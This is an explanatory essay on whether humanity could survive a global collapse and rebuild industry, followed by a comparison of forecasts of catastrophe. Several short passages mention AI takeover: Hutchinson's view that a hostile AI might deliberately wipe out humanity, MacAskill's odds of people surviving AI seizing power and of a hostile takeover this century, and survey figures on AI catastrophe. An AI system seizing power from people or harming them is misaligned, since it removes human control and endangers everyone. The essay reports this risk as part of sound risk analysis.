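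War is another possible shared cause. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after hurricanes and similar disasters, but those people can expect help. Rodriguez therefore predicts serious fighting after a collapse, which would die down once there was enough food for everyone still alive. A commenter thinks this gives too much weight to hunger, because leaders also fight for power, survivors might want revenge, and two groups that both want peace may still fight if each fears the other will strike first.

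Fighting could also cause deaths indirectly, because groups that spent the grace period raiding one another might start planting too late. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rodriguez, objected that this mistake would have to happen everywhere, including on both of New Zealand's main islands, and she agreed. She also doubts that conventional weapons could kill all of a scattered population of 800 million, since the Second World War killed about 75 million people.

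Surviving nuclear and biological weapons are a harder problem. Rodriguez thinks that groups barely able to feed themselves could not use them effectively, and that scattered bands would be difficult targets. The same commenter replied that people might regain the ability to use them within years or decades, before they had rebuilt treaties or reliable governments. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some armies would still function. Rodriguez's analysis has a serious gap here, because it by definition starts with nearly everything out of action and so leaves out partial collapse.

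Another commenter expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from much larger future arsenals, including drones that hunt down survivors. Scattering would offer little protection against an attacker that searched for every group. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) similarly considers humanity fairly resilient even to shocks that kill most people, but thinks an AI system with goals hostile to ours might wipe us out on purpose.

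The philosopher William MacAskill was more optimistic in a reply to her post. He put the chance that people would still exist after 2100, if AI took power from them, at above 50 per cent and perhaps 80 per cent or more. Keeping some people alive would take almost none of such a system's resources, so even a slight reason to do so might be enough. His estimate is one person's judgement about systems that do not yet exist.

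### Decline after the first generation

Rodriguez's test covers only about a generation, so a population can pass it while heading for extinction. A group of 1,000 that shrinks by 1 per cent a year still has about 740 members after 30 years, but falls below 100 after 230 years.

Small groups can also lose skills. Rodriguez used archery to explain this to Wiblin and Harris. Most pupils shoot worse than their teacher, so a skill survives only if there are enough pupils for one of them to match or surpass the teacher. She mentioned Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats and a group of Tasmanians who could no longer make fire, though researchers dispute the second example. But a population of several thousand Tasmanians survived for about 10,000 years cut off from the Australian mainland, even though they kept far fewer kinds of tools than people there.

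A second disaster could also strike while the population was still small. Rodriguez left this out of her original estimates, but argued in the interview that an unrelated asteroid or supervolcano would be extremely unlikely in the first decade. Our species' survival for about 300,000 years supports her. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, humans would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long. Even at that rate, the risk over 2,000 years would be 2 per cent. The estimate does not cover dangers that earlier people never faced, such as leftover weapons, and it may understate the natural risk because only a species that survived could make it.

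The two disasters might also be related. In the interview, Rodriguez described a scenario from MacAskill and the researcher John Halstead in which rival powers burn fossil fuels in an arms race and then go to war. The survivors are left with a hot climate and no technology for removing carbon from the air. Unlike a nuclear winter, this heat would not end within ten years, so stored food would not get people through it. Survival would depend much more on which places stayed cool enough for farming than on how many groups were alive at the start.

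### Islands and other refuges

Islands could protect people from several causes of global collapse. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, favours large islands such as New Zealand and continent-sized Australia. The surrounding sea moderates their climate, and they can close their borders. Small islands are more exposed to tsunamis and rising seas, and their economies are usually too small to be self-sufficient. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, also warn that birds could carry a disease past a closed border.

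*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) scored island nations from 0 to 1 as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic, using 14 national indicators. Australia scored highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). The scores rank the countries but are not probabilities of survival.

Modelling cited in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* suggests that a nuclear winter would cut New Zealand's crop yields by 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the war. With 3°C of cooling, wheat in the Canterbury region would ripen about 40 days late, and grain farther south might not ripen fully. But New Zealand exports much of its food, and a country that normally eats a quarter of what it produces could lose 61 per cent and still have more than it needs.

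Volcanic dust also dims the sun, so real eruptions are useful evidence here. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites a count of 1,850 eruptions in polar ice cores, 60 per cent of them in the Northern Hemisphere. That gives southern islands a modest advantage, though a very large southern eruption would remove it.

Dependence on trade may be the islands' greatest weakness. Boyd and Wilson's *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* treats the loss of trade as a danger in its own right. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and without imported fuel its farmers would struggle to bring in a harvest or deliver it to the cities. Medicines and spare parts would run short too. A commenter on Rodriguez's post suggested that if ships were still running, more refugees might arrive than the islands could feed.

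Australia and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people, about four times as many as in Rodriguez's calculation. A 99 per cent chance of dying out would be far too high an estimate for either country if it still had a government and farms. Their survival would make human extinction very unlikely even if every other region failed. But the two countries are close together, so a severe southern winter would hit both.

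Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, consider refuges underground or in space that would not depend on the Earth's surface. Unlike an island, these could in principle protect people if the surface were poisoned or lost its sunlight. They would have to grow food without sunlight and recycle their waste, and nobody has yet kept a few hundred people alive that way for a generation.

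## Whether industry could be rebuilt

How long survivors of a global collapse would take to rebuild industry depends largely on how many of three steps they could skip: taking up farming, building a complex society with towns and governments, and industrialising. Survivors in New Zealand might still have tractors, dams and engineers. People whose grandparents had gone back to foraging would have to take all three steps, starting roughly where everyone stood 12,000 years ago.

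### How long each step took

Farming is probably the easiest step to repeat. People domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*.

For the second step, Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, used the Seshat databank to score the complexity of 35 regions century by century. The score combines nine characteristics, including the size of a society, its levels of administration and its use of money. The regions developed at very different dates, so Wand and Hoyer shifted each history until its year zero was the century in which the score first passed a set threshold. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

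complexity = *b* + *a* / (1 + exp(−*c*(*t* − *d*))).

Here *b* is the low level of complexity at which societies start, and *a* + *b* is the high level at which they stop growing more complex. The parameter *c* is the steepness of the climb between the two levels, and *d* is its midpoint. The climb took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with tighter boundaries for the levels. Measuring the regions one by one gave an average of 2,200 years.

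This typical time comes only from the 23 regions whose scores passed the threshold. Wand and Hoyer had to leave out the other 12, including all those in Australia and Oceania. In most of the 23, conquerors or neighbours brought in part of the complexity. After a global collapse there would be no advanced neighbours. The Yellow River valley and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, where states arose without such neighbours, took more than 4,000 years. Societies also lost complexity at times, although *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that increases have been more common than decreases.

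Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophes, estimates that the three steps to rebuilding industry would take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years for establishing farming, 2,500 for building a complex society and 500 for industrialising.

| What survivors still have | Steps left | Jehn's typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging skills only | All three | 5,000 years |
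| Farming | Complex society, industry | 3,000 years |
| Farming, towns and governments | Industry | 500 years |
| All of these, plus books and machines | Part of the last step | Possibly much less than 500 years |

The first row is unlikely to apply everywhere, because more than a billion people already farm with few industrial inputs. Survivors could also shorten the last 500 years. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could buy machines and expertise from countries that had already industrialised, whereas survivors would have only what remained after the collapse.

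Jehn acknowledges a more serious limitation of his figures. They measure how long each step takes under good conditions, but not how long it may take to begin. Humans foraged for some 300,000 years before they farmed, and complex farming societies existed for thousands of years before any of them industrialised.

### Why industry began only once

The historian Bret Devereaux points out in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) that farming began independently in many places but industry in only one. He has not seen a plausible alternative route to industry that doesn't simply move the same technologies elsewhere. Britain's route depended on coal. Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing and the engines were used to pump out water. Engineers improved them there until they could also drive cotton mills.

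Rodriguez replies, in a separate draft on recovery, that we should expect industrialisation to have only one origin even if it was easy. By the eighteenth century trade connected most of the world, so industry spread from the first country to develop it before any other could do so independently. China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Some historians think China or Rome came close to an industrial revolution. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

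A single case can't settle this, so Rodriguez tries two assumptions. If the necessary conditions arise by chance at a constant rate, and the average wait after farming begins is *T* years, the probability that industry has begun after *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t* / *T*).

In her main case, *T* is 10,000 years, which gives a 39 per cent chance of industry within 5,000 years. In her pessimistic case, which assumes Britain was very lucky, *T* is 90,000 years and the chance is 5 per cent.

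She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than their ancestors.

| What differs after a collapse | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover equipment | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Better health and faster population growth | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and culture | × 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | × 0.9 to 1 |

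Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so the average wait falls to between 100 and 3,700 years in the main case and between 1,000 and 33,000 in the pessimistic one. Rodriguez compares these waits with the natural extinction rate of species like ours and puts the chance of recovering before humans die out at 97 per cent or more.

That conclusion depends most on the factor for institutions and culture, which is the largest and which she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be between 0.5 and 9 times as fast as the first time, so it could be slower. Her ranges are also for the average wait. If the average is 3,700 years, there is still a 5 per cent chance of waiting more than 11,000. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought lasting stagnation somewhat more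 likely than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change.

### Copying and salvage

On the other hand, a factor of at most 2 for surviving knowledge seems low. Much of what made Britain special explains why people there invented steam engines and spinning machines, but it matters less to people who already know that such machines work and can take one apart.

According to A Happier World's summary of a chapter in *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill argues that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries. There would be about 80 million of them, as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have buildings, tools and machines to use or copy, and probably some engineers and chemists.

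A single idea or surviving tool could save survivors a lot of time. Lewis Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that the Romans could have built a microscope, since he made glass himself in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, but they had no idea that there was anything to look for. Survivors who knew that invisible organisms cause disease could skip centuries of mistaken medicine. Rodriguez notes that people took 200 to 300 years to make the first precise metal screws, but survivors who found one in an old lathe could use it to cut more.

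Metals would be easier to get than they were the first time. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but most of the metal they extracted is still above ground. Dartnell says even badly corroded steel is a very rich ore, which people could smelt a thousand years after a collapse. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, which would be about 375 tonnes per person if 80 million people survived. Other materials would be harder to recover. Broken concrete is just rubble, much of the phosphorus in fertiliser washes away, and miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. People could extract sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but that takes more work.

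People have built surprisingly advanced things from scrap. During the Bosnian war, civilians made floating generators from car alternators. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop starting from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. But in both cases the builders had modern knowledge and plenty of fairly new parts. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports that when the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, it worked for about thirty seconds.

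The best time for copying would be the first few decades, while machines still run and people remember how to use them. One reader of Rodriguez's draft expects that, after most kinds of collapse, survivors would have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. That might be possible for a surviving country with a working steel mill, but it seems far too optimistic for scattered villages, where most people would be growing food. A society could count as industrial again without today's chip factories, because the technology of 1900 would be enough to make fertiliser from mined minerals, run railways and generate electricity.

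### Coal, wood and water

Industry needs a lot of heat to make iron, cement, glass and bricks. Britain got most of it from shallow coal, much of which is gone. Dartnell thinks oil would be a problem, since drillers have taken the oil that was easiest to reach. He is much less worried about coal, because large amounts remain near the surface in countries such as China and Russia.

The world's known coal reserves are about a trillion tonnes, and people burn a little under 1 per cent of that each year. Britain probably mined two to three billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850. If survivors could reach only 1 per cent of today's reserves with simple tools, they would have about four times as much as Britain used to industrialise. Rodriguez points out that North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850.

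Surface coal mines like those in Wyoming use explosives and enormous excavators to remove the rock above the coal, and abandoned pits can fill with water. The location of the remaining coal also matters as much as the quantity. Wyoming is far from any seaport, and survivors in a region without coal would not benefit from coal on another continent until they had ships or railways. If the collapse came in a century or two, there could also be much less coal left.

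MacAskill has therefore suggested buying coal mines to keep some coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?*, which John Halstead wrote after about 50 hours of research, estimates that closing the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion over twenty years, including lost royalties. In many places the law would not allow a buyer to close a mine. A commenter on Halstead's post put the chance that industry would never recover from a collapse at 5 per cent, and guessed that doubling the remaining fossil fuels would remove only a twentieth of that risk. Another thought it would be cheaper to buy coal and store it near water for survivors to use. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that even people who take the problem seriously don't expect coal to determine whether industry recovers.

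Charcoal can replace coal in furnaces. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations (Lall 2015, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, citing an essay by Dartnell). The difficulty is finding enough land to grow the wood. BBC Science Focus' *What if the ancient Carboniferous forests hadn't created the oil and gas* notes that wood holds about half as much energy as coal and was already scarce in sixteenth-century Britain, when fewer than 10 million people lived there.

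If a hectare of woodland grows 4 tonnes of wood a year, replacing the 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain mined in 1850 would take 100 million tonnes of wood from 25 million hectares, which is more than the area of Great Britain. Smelting the 2.3 million tonnes of iron that Britain made that year would take woodland covering only about a tenth of the island, if 4 tonnes of wood make a tonne of charcoal and a tonne of charcoal smelts a tonne of iron. A society could therefore make iron with wood, but it would need much more forest than Britain had to heat its homes, fire its bricks and run its engines on wood as well.

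After a catastrophe that killed most people, there would be more forest. Dartnell expects trees to return to abandoned farmland within a decade or two. The world's present forests alone would provide about 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. If the population then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach 800 million in about 230 years and 8 billion in about 460, so people would have a few centuries before wood became scarce again almost everywhere.

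Water and wind could supply much of the rest. Dartnell imagines a society that combines medieval windmills and waterwheels with modern generators, since magnets and copper wire are simple once someone explains them. Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so such a windmill could supply only one or two people at today's standard of living. Existing dams would help far more, because they generate over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, or more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours for each of 80 million people. Most of those dams would be too far away or would break down, but even a fiftieth of their output would run many workshops.

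Solar panels are a poor choice for rebuilding, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight to raise steam, but Dartnell doubts that they could easily reach the temperatures of a blast furnace. In *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), which reprints part of his essay, he concludes that industry would still have to burn something. Electricity can supply more of the heat than he suggests. Norway and Sweden smelted iron ore in electric furnaces in the early twentieth century, although these still used some coke or charcoal.

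Dartnell's answer to whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", and only with a fairly small population. Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible* argues more confidently that inventors would have found other ways, but relies mainly on faith in human ingenuity. A shortage of fuel would probably slow recovery, and recovery would probably begin where fuel was available. The shortage is unlikely to prevent recovery altogether, at least after a first collapse, because there would still be the remaining coal, regrown forests and rivers.

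### A less stable climate

Climate could hold survivors back at an earlier step, farming. If farming became possible only when the climate settled after the last ice age, an unstable climate might make it impossible again. Rodriguez worries that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

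MacAskill finds it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees of warming would lead directly to collapse (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). But a climate that a rich civilisation could endure might still be too harsh for villagers with hand tools and no way of importing food. Tropical farmers, who rely least on industry now, would suffer most from the heat.

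Warming alone would not bring back ice-age conditions, when temperatures in some regions swung by many degrees within decades. People today farm from Finland to the Sahel, so some places would probably suit crops even in a much hotter world. But survivors might not be able to reach those places with suitable seed.

### How skills disappear

Coal and metal are useless to people who have forgotten how to use them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich based a theory of how people lose skills on the isolated Tasmanians. They had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians and had stopped making bone tools that their ancestors had used.

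Henrich's model puts numbers on the idea that a skill survives if some pupils match their teacher. In each generation, *N* learners copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but learners vary, and *β* measures how much. The average skill then changes by

*β*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*.

A skill declines when this is negative. If *α* is 4 times *β*, as it might be for a simple skill, about 31 learners are enough to maintain it. If *α* is 8 times *β*, it takes about 1,700 learners, and at 12 times about 91,000. The population needed therefore rises much faster than the difficulty of the skill.

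Critics doubt Henrich's claim that Tasmanians lost tools because their population was small. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the number and complexity of foragers' tools depend more on their environment and way of life than on population size. Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues also objected that people in small societies often learn from their parents, not from the best expert available, and that the evidence linking population to technology is weak. A study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd supports Henrich. It found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, but it covered only ten Pacific island societies.

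In clearer cases, people lost skills they still needed. Rodriguez cites the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, whose people lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and were stuck there for generations. People also cannot always work out how to make something by looking at it. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after Rome fell and did not fully master it again until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon was still standing.

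Books would change Henrich's calculation, because pupils can use a manual to correct a teacher's mistakes. If a manual reduced *α* from 8*β* to 6*β*, the number of learners needed would fall from 1,700 to about 230. Manuals help much less with skills that depend on touch and judgement, such as recognising when steel is ready to pour. Learning industrial skills also requires working equipment. A community of 5,000 could teach its children the theory of blast furnaces for centuries, but nobody would get any practice until the community had the resources to build one.

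### Libraries and seed banks

It would be very hard for a war to destroy every copy of a common chemistry textbook. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. By Rodriguez's count, some 700,000 of them are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and about 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

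After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the 500,000 most important volumes and burying ten copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway.

Dartnell thinks the main problem is that ordinary libraries are badly organised for rebuilding industry. A modern engineering book explains how to run a process with equipment that survivors could not make. They would need instructions for each intermediate stage, such as how to build a crude kiln and use its bricks to build a better one. The Long Now Foundation has started a collection called the Manual for Civilization for this reason. The foundation's director, Alexander Rose, warns that knowledge is not enough, because aqueducts are useless without a society to maintain them. *Irrecoverable collapse*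 mentions an archive that the Arch Mission Foundation has sent to the Moon, but a society able to retrieve it would already have rebuilt industry.

Trying out the instructions for rebuilding industry would show which ones work. Dartnell would like to give a group of engineers basic tools and an island for a year. He admits that a real society needs thousands of people and that rebuilding one takes decades. Even so, the exercise could reveal missing steps while there are still experts who can fill them in.

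Seeds need more care than books because they die. Many farmers now buy hybrid varieties, and seed saved from those crops grows into uneven plants that usually yield less. Dartnell suggests storing older varieties that breed true. The Svalbard vault in Arctic Norway holds more than a million samples of about 500 seeds each, as a backup for other seed banks. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

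Seed banks could restore lost crops within a decade, provided that people can reach them and have enough other food to wait. The stored seeds could not feed anyone in the first years. If each wheat seed produces 30 more, a sample of 500 becomes 13.5 million after three harvests, enough to sow about 4 hectares. After six harvests, there would be enough to sow about 100,000 hectares.

### What kind of world would recover

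Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but doesn't think anyone can rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, and that they might be much worse than today's.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse* asks readers to imagine 100 worlds that collapse and then regain their technology, and to estimate how many would end up with better values and how many with worse. One reader, who had discussed the question in a reading group, guessed 55 better and 45 worse. Another argued that history could easily have gone worse, for instance if the Nazi or Soviet empire had become dominant, so rerunning it would be risky. A third replied that different empires might equally have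 led to more egalitarian economies, and saw no reason to think our history was unusually lucky.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues provide some evidence for Belfield's worry in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They tested 17 possible causes of the growth of complex societies, and the best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. If states formed the same way again, those best at war would have an advantage, whatever their values. Survivors would also have scrap steel and perhaps leftover guns from the start.

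Belfield's concern is hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's optimism about speed, because Rodriguez's estimate relies mainly on courts, property rights and scientific habits surviving the collapse. If they survived, the recovered world would probably resemble ours and arrive fairly soon, whereas a recovery without them would be slower and lead to a society whose values are much harder to predict, since today's constitutions could have little influence after 3,000 years.

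A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* objects that a global totalitarian government would need advanced technology and a highly organised society, so it could arise only after most of the recovery. That is probably true of a world government, but brutal governments could rule recovering regions long before then, as they did in many ancient states.

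## Estimates of how likely a global collapse is

The probability that industrial civilisation collapses and never returns is the product of three probabilities: that a global catastrophe happens, that the catastrophe causes a global collapse, and that nobody ever rebuilds industry afterwards. People often quote one of these as if it were another. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary forecasters.

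| | Catastrophe this century | Collapse, given a catastrophe | No recovery, given a collapse | Global collapse | Unrecovered collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The two differ only twofold about catastrophe, but tenfold about collapse and fortyfold about unrecovered collapse.

Surveys mostly ask about catastrophe, measured in deaths, because deaths are easier to define than collapse. Yet a disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people might not cause a collapse, since European governments survived losing a far larger share of their people to the Black Death. Collapse could also come before the deaths, as in a long worldwide blackout, when people would die after critical systems failed. A survey that counts deaths would include this case if enough people died quickly.

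### Counting years without a collapse

No global collapse has ever happened, but the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that before looking at the record we find every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, the chance of another year without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next *m* years cancels most of the terms and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event is therefore

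*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

| Start of the record | Years without a global collapse | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | 81 | 55% |
| Industrial civilisation | 225 | 31% |
| First states | 5,000 | 2% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.03% |

Each starting point has a drawback. Counting from the first states, about 5,000 years ago, mostly includes years when there was no worldwide industrial system, and those years provide almost no evidence about how likely one is to collapse. Counting from 1800 is more sensible, but few people then depended on machines for their food. Counting from 1945 includes only years with nuclear weapons, but that record is short.

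When the record is short, the estimate depends largely on the starting assumption. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives a 99 per cent chance (100/101) of collapse in the first century, and each year without a collapse lowers the estimate for the century that follows. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, which gives more weight to yearly probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. After 225 years of industry without a collapse, it gives about a 17 per cent chance of collapse in the next century, compared with 31 per cent under Laplace's rule.

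The rule also treats every year as equally risky. Including the nineteenth century therefore makes the estimate of today's risk too low if Manheim is right that technology makes society more fragile, or too high if people learn from near misses. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, add that some disasters would have left nobody to record them. Collapse would usually leave survivors, but they might not be calculating probabilities, so people who do calculate them will tend to find no collapse in their past, whatever the true risk.

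The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which introduces Seth Baum's reply to Beard and colleagues, concludes that past events cannot quantify the risk of the most severe catastrophes. This is nearly right, though the past is strong evidence against very high annual risks. If the chance of global collapse had been 10 per cent a year, industrial civilisation would almost certainly not have lasted 225 years. But it had an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long if the annual risk was 0.1 per cent, and a 98 per cent chance if the risk was 0.01 per cent. Both values fit the record, but the first implies a 10 per cent chance of collapse in the next century and the second a 1 per cent chance, so the record is not enough for a reliable forecast.

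Estimates vary widely even for events that have happened before. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used different methods to estimate the chance per decade of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Extrapolating from recent, smaller storms gave 0.7 per cent. Assuming an even chance of another such storm within 165 years, the time since the last one, gave 4.1 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession gave about 11 per cent.

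The probability of an unprecedented event is still hard to estimate after breaking the event into more familiar steps. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a worker would be infected by the chance that the infection would spread outside the laboratory, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

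### Estimates based on judgement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 and 1 per cent.

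The table compares the superforecasters' estimates for each cause with those the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020) and those seven Samotsvety forecasters made in October 2024.

| Cause | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Samotsvety: over a million deaths in one of the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
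| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.1% | 23% (any war) |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3.3% | 2.2% (biological weapons) |
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| Climate change | No figure | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| AI | 2.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Any cause | 9% | 17% | No figure |

Samotsvety's question, which uses a threshold of a million deaths, is the least informative about collapse. A million deaths is about 0.01 per cent of humanity, and Covid passed that threshold without bringing down industrial civilisation. Samotsvety's climate figure, with individual answers from 1 to 5 per cent, is therefore weak evidence on whether climate change could cause a collapse.

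Ord estimates the risk of a far worse outcome, an existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction, collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny. His total of one in six leaves out any collapse from which people would recover, and more than half of it comes from AI, which might destroy humanity's potential without causing a collapse first. People often quote the figure as the chance that civilisation ends, but it measures a different risk.

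Nuclear war ranks first among the superforecasters' causes of mass death but low on Ord's list, because Ord thinks people would probably survive it and rebuild. The superforecasters also gave nuclear war a lower chance of causing extinction than AI, with medians of 0.07 per cent and 0.38 per cent, as reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Dividing these by the catastrophe figures suggests that about 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18 per cent of AI catastrophes. These ratios are rough, because the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe may come from different people.

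The chance that a catastrophe leads to collapse may also differ by cause. Suppose half of all nuclear catastrophes would cause a global collapse, by destroying power grids and ports, but only a tenth of catastrophic pandemics would. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war would then add 2 percentage points to the risk of collapse and disease about 0.2, although a nuclear catastrophe is only about twice as likely as one caused by disease.

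In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the chance of a hostile AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent. He thought most of the risk came from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. He also gave a 35 per cent chance of stagnation, by which he meant that economic growth would slow without a global catastrophe.

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts and others estimated the chance that more than 10 per cent of people would die within a five-year period, under scenarios that differed in how fast AI improved by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, while in the slow one it remains a capable assistant.

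| Median AI expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | About 67% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progresses rapidly. Some respondents attributed most of the risk to AI because they thought it would play a part in almost any war or pandemic. Others considered nuclear war and disease serious dangers in their own right. So part of the disagreement about AI's share is over how to classify a disaster with several causes.

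Some surveys do not ask for a probability. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) asked respondents to choose one of five descriptions of the next two and ten years, from "calm" to "stormy". The "stormy" option describes "global catastrophic risks" as "looming". One respondent might choose it if they thought a catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance of happening, and another only if they thought the chance was 50 per cent.

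### Kemp's forecast

Luke Kemp also ranks outcomes instead of giving a percentage. In a passage from *Goliath's Curse*, quoted by Bacchus (2026) in *Thought for Today*, Kemp describes three possible futures for today's global hierarchy. He considers the first, which he calls "self-termination", the most likely. In the second, people remain dominated by the hierarchy permanently, and in the third they bring it under control. He considers the third highly unlikely because societies have rarely reversed inequality and established deep democracy for long.

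That is a good reason to doubt the third future, but it does not show that self-termination is more likely than lasting tyranny. Kemp bases that claim on his wider argument that inequality makes societies fragile, which the evidence from past states only partly supports. Even if self-termination is the most likely of the three outcomes, its probability could be only just over a third, and Kemp gives no date for it. A New York Times headline of October 2025 attributed to Kemp's book the claim that apocalypse has "a 1-in-3 chance", but included no definition of apocalypse and no date.

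### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports large disagreements among the tournament's participants and "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument. The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure.

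The superforecasters' estimates may be lower partly because they expected AI to develop more slowly, but most of the gap must come from differing views about what advanced AI would do. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2 to 1 per cent when told to assume that AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so the gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

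In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared forecasts on 38 short-term questions with the outcomes. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to four AI results that occurred, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent. One was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

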